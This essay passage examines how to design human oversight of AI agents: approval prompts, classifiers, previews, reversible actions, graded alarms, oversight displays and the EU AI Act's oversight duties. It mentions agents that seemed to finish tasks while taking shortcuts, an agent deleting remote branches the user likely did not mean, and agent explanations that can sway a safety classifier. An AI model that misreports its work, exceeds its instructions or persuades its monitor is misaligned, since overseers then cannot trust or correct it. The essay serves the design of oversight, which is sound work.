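A more direct remedy is to show fewer prompts. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without any check, because reading changes nothing and the user can reverse edits using a record of earlier versions. An automatic classifier checks riskier actions, and the user has to decide only if it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session.

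Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. If the same share applied to the company with a million actions a year, prompting only for irreversible actions would mean 8,000 prompts. At ten seconds each, they would take about 22 hours a year, compared with nearly 2,800 hours for a prompt before every action.

The prompts would also be more worth reading. If all 100 harmful actions were irreversible, one prompt in 80 would concern real harm, instead of one in 10,000. Harmful actions would still be about as rare among the prompts as the targets that people often missed in the baggage-search experiments.

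The drawback is that nobody sees the actions that the sorting wrongly treats as minor, such as `make clean` in a project where it deletes source code. The 0.8% is also an estimate by an AI model that looked at each action separately, so the figure could miss harm that builds up over several steps.

### Showing what will happen

A preview spares a user from working out a command's effects herself, for example by listing the files it would delete. The best evidence that previews help comes from AI models rather than people. The approver in Caper blocked far fewer harmless commands when it was given the effects of a trial run than when it was given only the conversation. Manzey's students readily used a quick check, which suggests that people would use such information too.

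The preview should appear in the prompt itself. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and Akhawe and Felt recorded no one opening the technical details in Firefox. If the only sign that a command will delete customer records is behind a link, hardly anyone will see it.

A preview is also safer if software produces it from the storage system's records than if the agent describes its own command, because a fluent explanation can persuade the person reading it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier reads because they might lead it to approve something dangerous. In tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching risky actions.

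Previews take time and computing power, and some effects are impossible to show. A system can list who will receive an email but not what they will do with it. An incomplete preview may be worse than none if the user assumes it shows every effect.

### Delaying an action or making it reversible

A short delay, like the one some email programs add before sending a message, gives people time to notice a mistake. A system can also hold an agent's finished work until somebody else releases it. According to Anthropic, agents at Adobe build and check price and promotion pages, and engineers then receive the finished changes for review.

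A delay helps only if someone reviews the action before the delay ends. If the agent's deletion waits ten minutes while the engineer is at lunch, the files are still deleted. Staging avoids this because nothing takes effect until a person approves it, but reviewers can approve a finished page as automatically as they approve a command. The report on Adobe's system doesn't include how many errors the engineers catch.

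Making an action reversible helps even when the engineer misunderstood the prompt, because she can restore the files after a customer complains. It is the only design here that doesn't require anyone to pay attention at the right moment.

Backups have limits, however. The company must pay to store the files, and the law may require it to erase some of them when a customer asks. Restoring a confidential file doesn't make people who have read it forget what it said. A backup also helps only if the agent can't delete it.

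In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that two sets of actions can let an agent do the same work but differ greatly in how easily people can undo them. A single command may do as much as hundreds of clicks, with no chance to stop halfway. Their survey lists permission limits, questions to a person and rollback among the ways to control agents, but does not test them.

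### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

Most prompts and alarms look the same whether the danger is unlikely or nearly certain. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz (1988) tested alarms that used colours or spoken words to show how likely a problem was. People had to keep a moving target on course while judging whether a set of numbers indicated a problem. These alarms could help them divide their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their workload.

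The company's monitor could combine its looser and stricter thresholds in this way. Actions suspicious enough to pass the stricter threshold would raise a red alarm, and those that passed only the looser one would raise an amber alarm:

| Alarm | Number a year | Harmful actions among them | Share of true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1,090 | 90 | About 1 in 12 |
| Amber | 9,008 | 9 | About 1 in 1,000 |

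The engineer could respond to red alarms at once and review amber ones in batches when she had time. With a single looser alarm, she would have to give all 10,098 alarms the same attention. But she might soon ignore amber entirely, and would then miss nine harmful actions a year. When harm must be stopped quickly, reviewing amber alarms in batches is little better than ignoring them.

Later evidence is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe's experiment with student pilots found no benefit from three levels of alert over two. Graded alarms also depend on the monitor's estimates being roughly right. If half of the actions it rates as almost certainly safe are harmful, amber alerts will reassure people about actions that should worry them.

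### Displays that show limits and present state

An alarm can warn only of problems that its designers foresaw. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, proposed displays that would help operators notice unforeseen problems too. Such a display shows the limits within which the whole process has to stay, as well as whether each pump or valve is working. If water flows into a tank faster than it flows out but the level doesn't rise, the operator can see that something is wrong even without an alarm for that leak.

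Vicente and his colleagues tested the idea with a simulated plant that heated and stored water. People whose display also showed how water and energy should balance generally diagnosed faults better than people who saw only the state of the equipment.

Such a display might show which folders an agent can reach, how many files it has changed, how long each change can still be undone and whether the monitor is running. The engineer could then notice that an agent told to clear temporary files had access to customer records, before the agent tried to use that access. A similar display would have shown the controller in Zurich that his conflict alert was off.

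Designers need to study the work closely to find the limits worth showing, which takes a lot of effort. The limits are easier to find for a water tank, where physics determines how fast it should fill, than for an office, where no law of nature determines how many files an agent should delete to clear out a folder.

### Prompts that make people think first

Another approach is to make it harder to agree without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or click to request it.

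The designs that interrupted people made them less likely to follow wrong advice than the designs that only added an explanation. People still followed some wrong advice, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The interruptions also helped people who enjoy thinking hard about problems more than they helped those who don't.

An agent system could ask the engineer to pick the folders she wants to clear before it shows her the agent's list, and then highlight any folder that only the agent chose. This would catch the customer records if she left them out of her own selection. If she had to pick folders for every command, she would soon turn the feature off, as many Claude Code users have done with ordinary prompts. It makes more sense to ask her once at the start of a task, or before an irreversible action.

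### One prompt, rewritten

Anthropic recorded an incident that closely resembles the deletion example. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent listed the branches on a remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

Suppose the storage agent shows the engineer a similar command and asks whether to run it:

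`find . -type f -atime +365 -delete`

It means "delete every file in this folder, and in any folder inside it, that nobody has opened for more than a year". The prompt doesn't indicate which folder this is, what it contains or whether she can get the files back. She has asked the agent to clear old files, and this looks like a way to do it, so she will probably approve. A better prompt would give her the facts she needs:

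| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| What will change | This will delete 4,212 files: 4,000 temporary exports and 212 customer records. |
| What you can't undo | The storage system erases deleted files after ten minutes. The customer records have no other copy. |
| Why you are seeing this | You asked to "clear old files" and did not mention customer records. Of the 212 customers, 187 still have open accounts. |
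| Your choices | Delete only the exports. Move all the files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. Delete everything. Stop. |

The software produces all of this text, not the agent. It counts the files by running the same search without the instruction to delete. It gets the ten minutes from the storage system's settings, the open accounts from the customer database and the engineer's words from her original request. If it can't reach the database, it should display that it couldn't check whether the accounts are open, rather than leave the line out.

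The choices a prompt offers matter as much as the facts it shows. With a bare prompt, she can only approve the whole command or refuse it and hold up the work. With this one, she can delete the exports and leave the records alone, and the screen can make that option the most prominent, as Google did with the safe choice in Chrome. The slow engineer could move everything to the 30-day folder and then have all afternoon to find her colleague.

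This prompt is a made-up example, and nobody has tested it. The company would have to connect the agent to its customer database and keep that database accurate. If the prompt appeared 50 times a day, the engineer would probably stop reading it too.

### What people want from an oversight interface

Few researchers have asked overseers what they need. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops, each with three people from computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

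The participants wanted to understand their role, see how the AI system reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful and talk to other overseers. They then designed interfaces on paper. Faas and colleagues drew up 12 considerations for designers from the participants' ideas and research on what makes work satisfying. Motivation matters because a bored overseer will miss things even when a good display shows them. The workshops did not measure whether any of the designs helped people catch more errors. The overseer of a grading system also has more time than the overseer of an agent that deletes files, because a teacher can correct a grade before students see it.

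Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork for *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish steering an agent (setting its task, limits and permissions before it starts) from monitoring it live and auditing what it has done.

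In the laboratory, agents sometimes appeared to complete a task, but the researchers later found that the agents had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The researchers examined the results and logs after each run instead of watching the agents continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about live monitoring. Audit findings can help someone steer the next run.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They write that "a pause button does not help" unless the user can tell when to press it. Developers usually try to make agents seamless, but oversight needs some deliberate friction. It is hard to decide where to put that friction, since adding it at every step produces the 97% approval rate.

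An untested proposal from an online forum would let people oversee agents within seconds by replacing text with pictures, since people notice colours and movement faster than they read. An interface could colour an agent's words to show the output of a probe for deception, have the agent label its activities with emojis, or show hundreds of agents as a swarm of moving dots.

Such a display could speed up detection, but it would help much less with understanding. An engineer who sees a dot turn red knows that something may be wrong with an agent, but she still has to find out what it is doing. The colours would also be no more accurate than the probe behind them. The proposal seems to work best when the response is simple, such as pausing any agent whose dot turns red and then investigating.

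### Whose job is it?

There is a good argument for leaving some decisions to users, since they may be the only ones who know whether "clean up old branches" was supposed to include the remote ones. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed. In most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. Asking the user would have settled whether it was. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, but it still recommends that people review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

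Some companies go further and present the user as the main safeguard. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any time (quoted in Passi and Singh).

Passi and Singh think this puts the burden on the wrong people. A user who has a button but not the time, information or authority to use it well can be blamed for a failure she could not have prevented. They want developers to make agents easier to inspect and steer, and employers to give overseers training, time and authority.

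Anthropic also opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to focus on whether people are in a position to intervene. The company benefits when customers let its agents run longer, but the planted-command test and the browser research support its argument against constant prompts. Neither study shows that people intervene effectively once the prompts are gone.

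A sensible division of responsibility would give each party the work it can do. The user can explain what she wants and decide the cases that depend on her wishes. The developer can find out what a command will do, make the command reversible where possible and avoid asking about trivial steps. The employer can give whoever sees the prompt time to read it. If people refuse only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, the developer needs safeguards that don't depend on their refusal.

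The EU AI Act similarly divides the work between the providers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

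The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and justice, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, but one that clears old files from a company's storage probably would not.

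Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system as well as stop it. But it sets no minimum for how many harmful actions they must catch, so a company could give its overseers all the required information and controls without ever testing whether they refuse a planted dangerous command.
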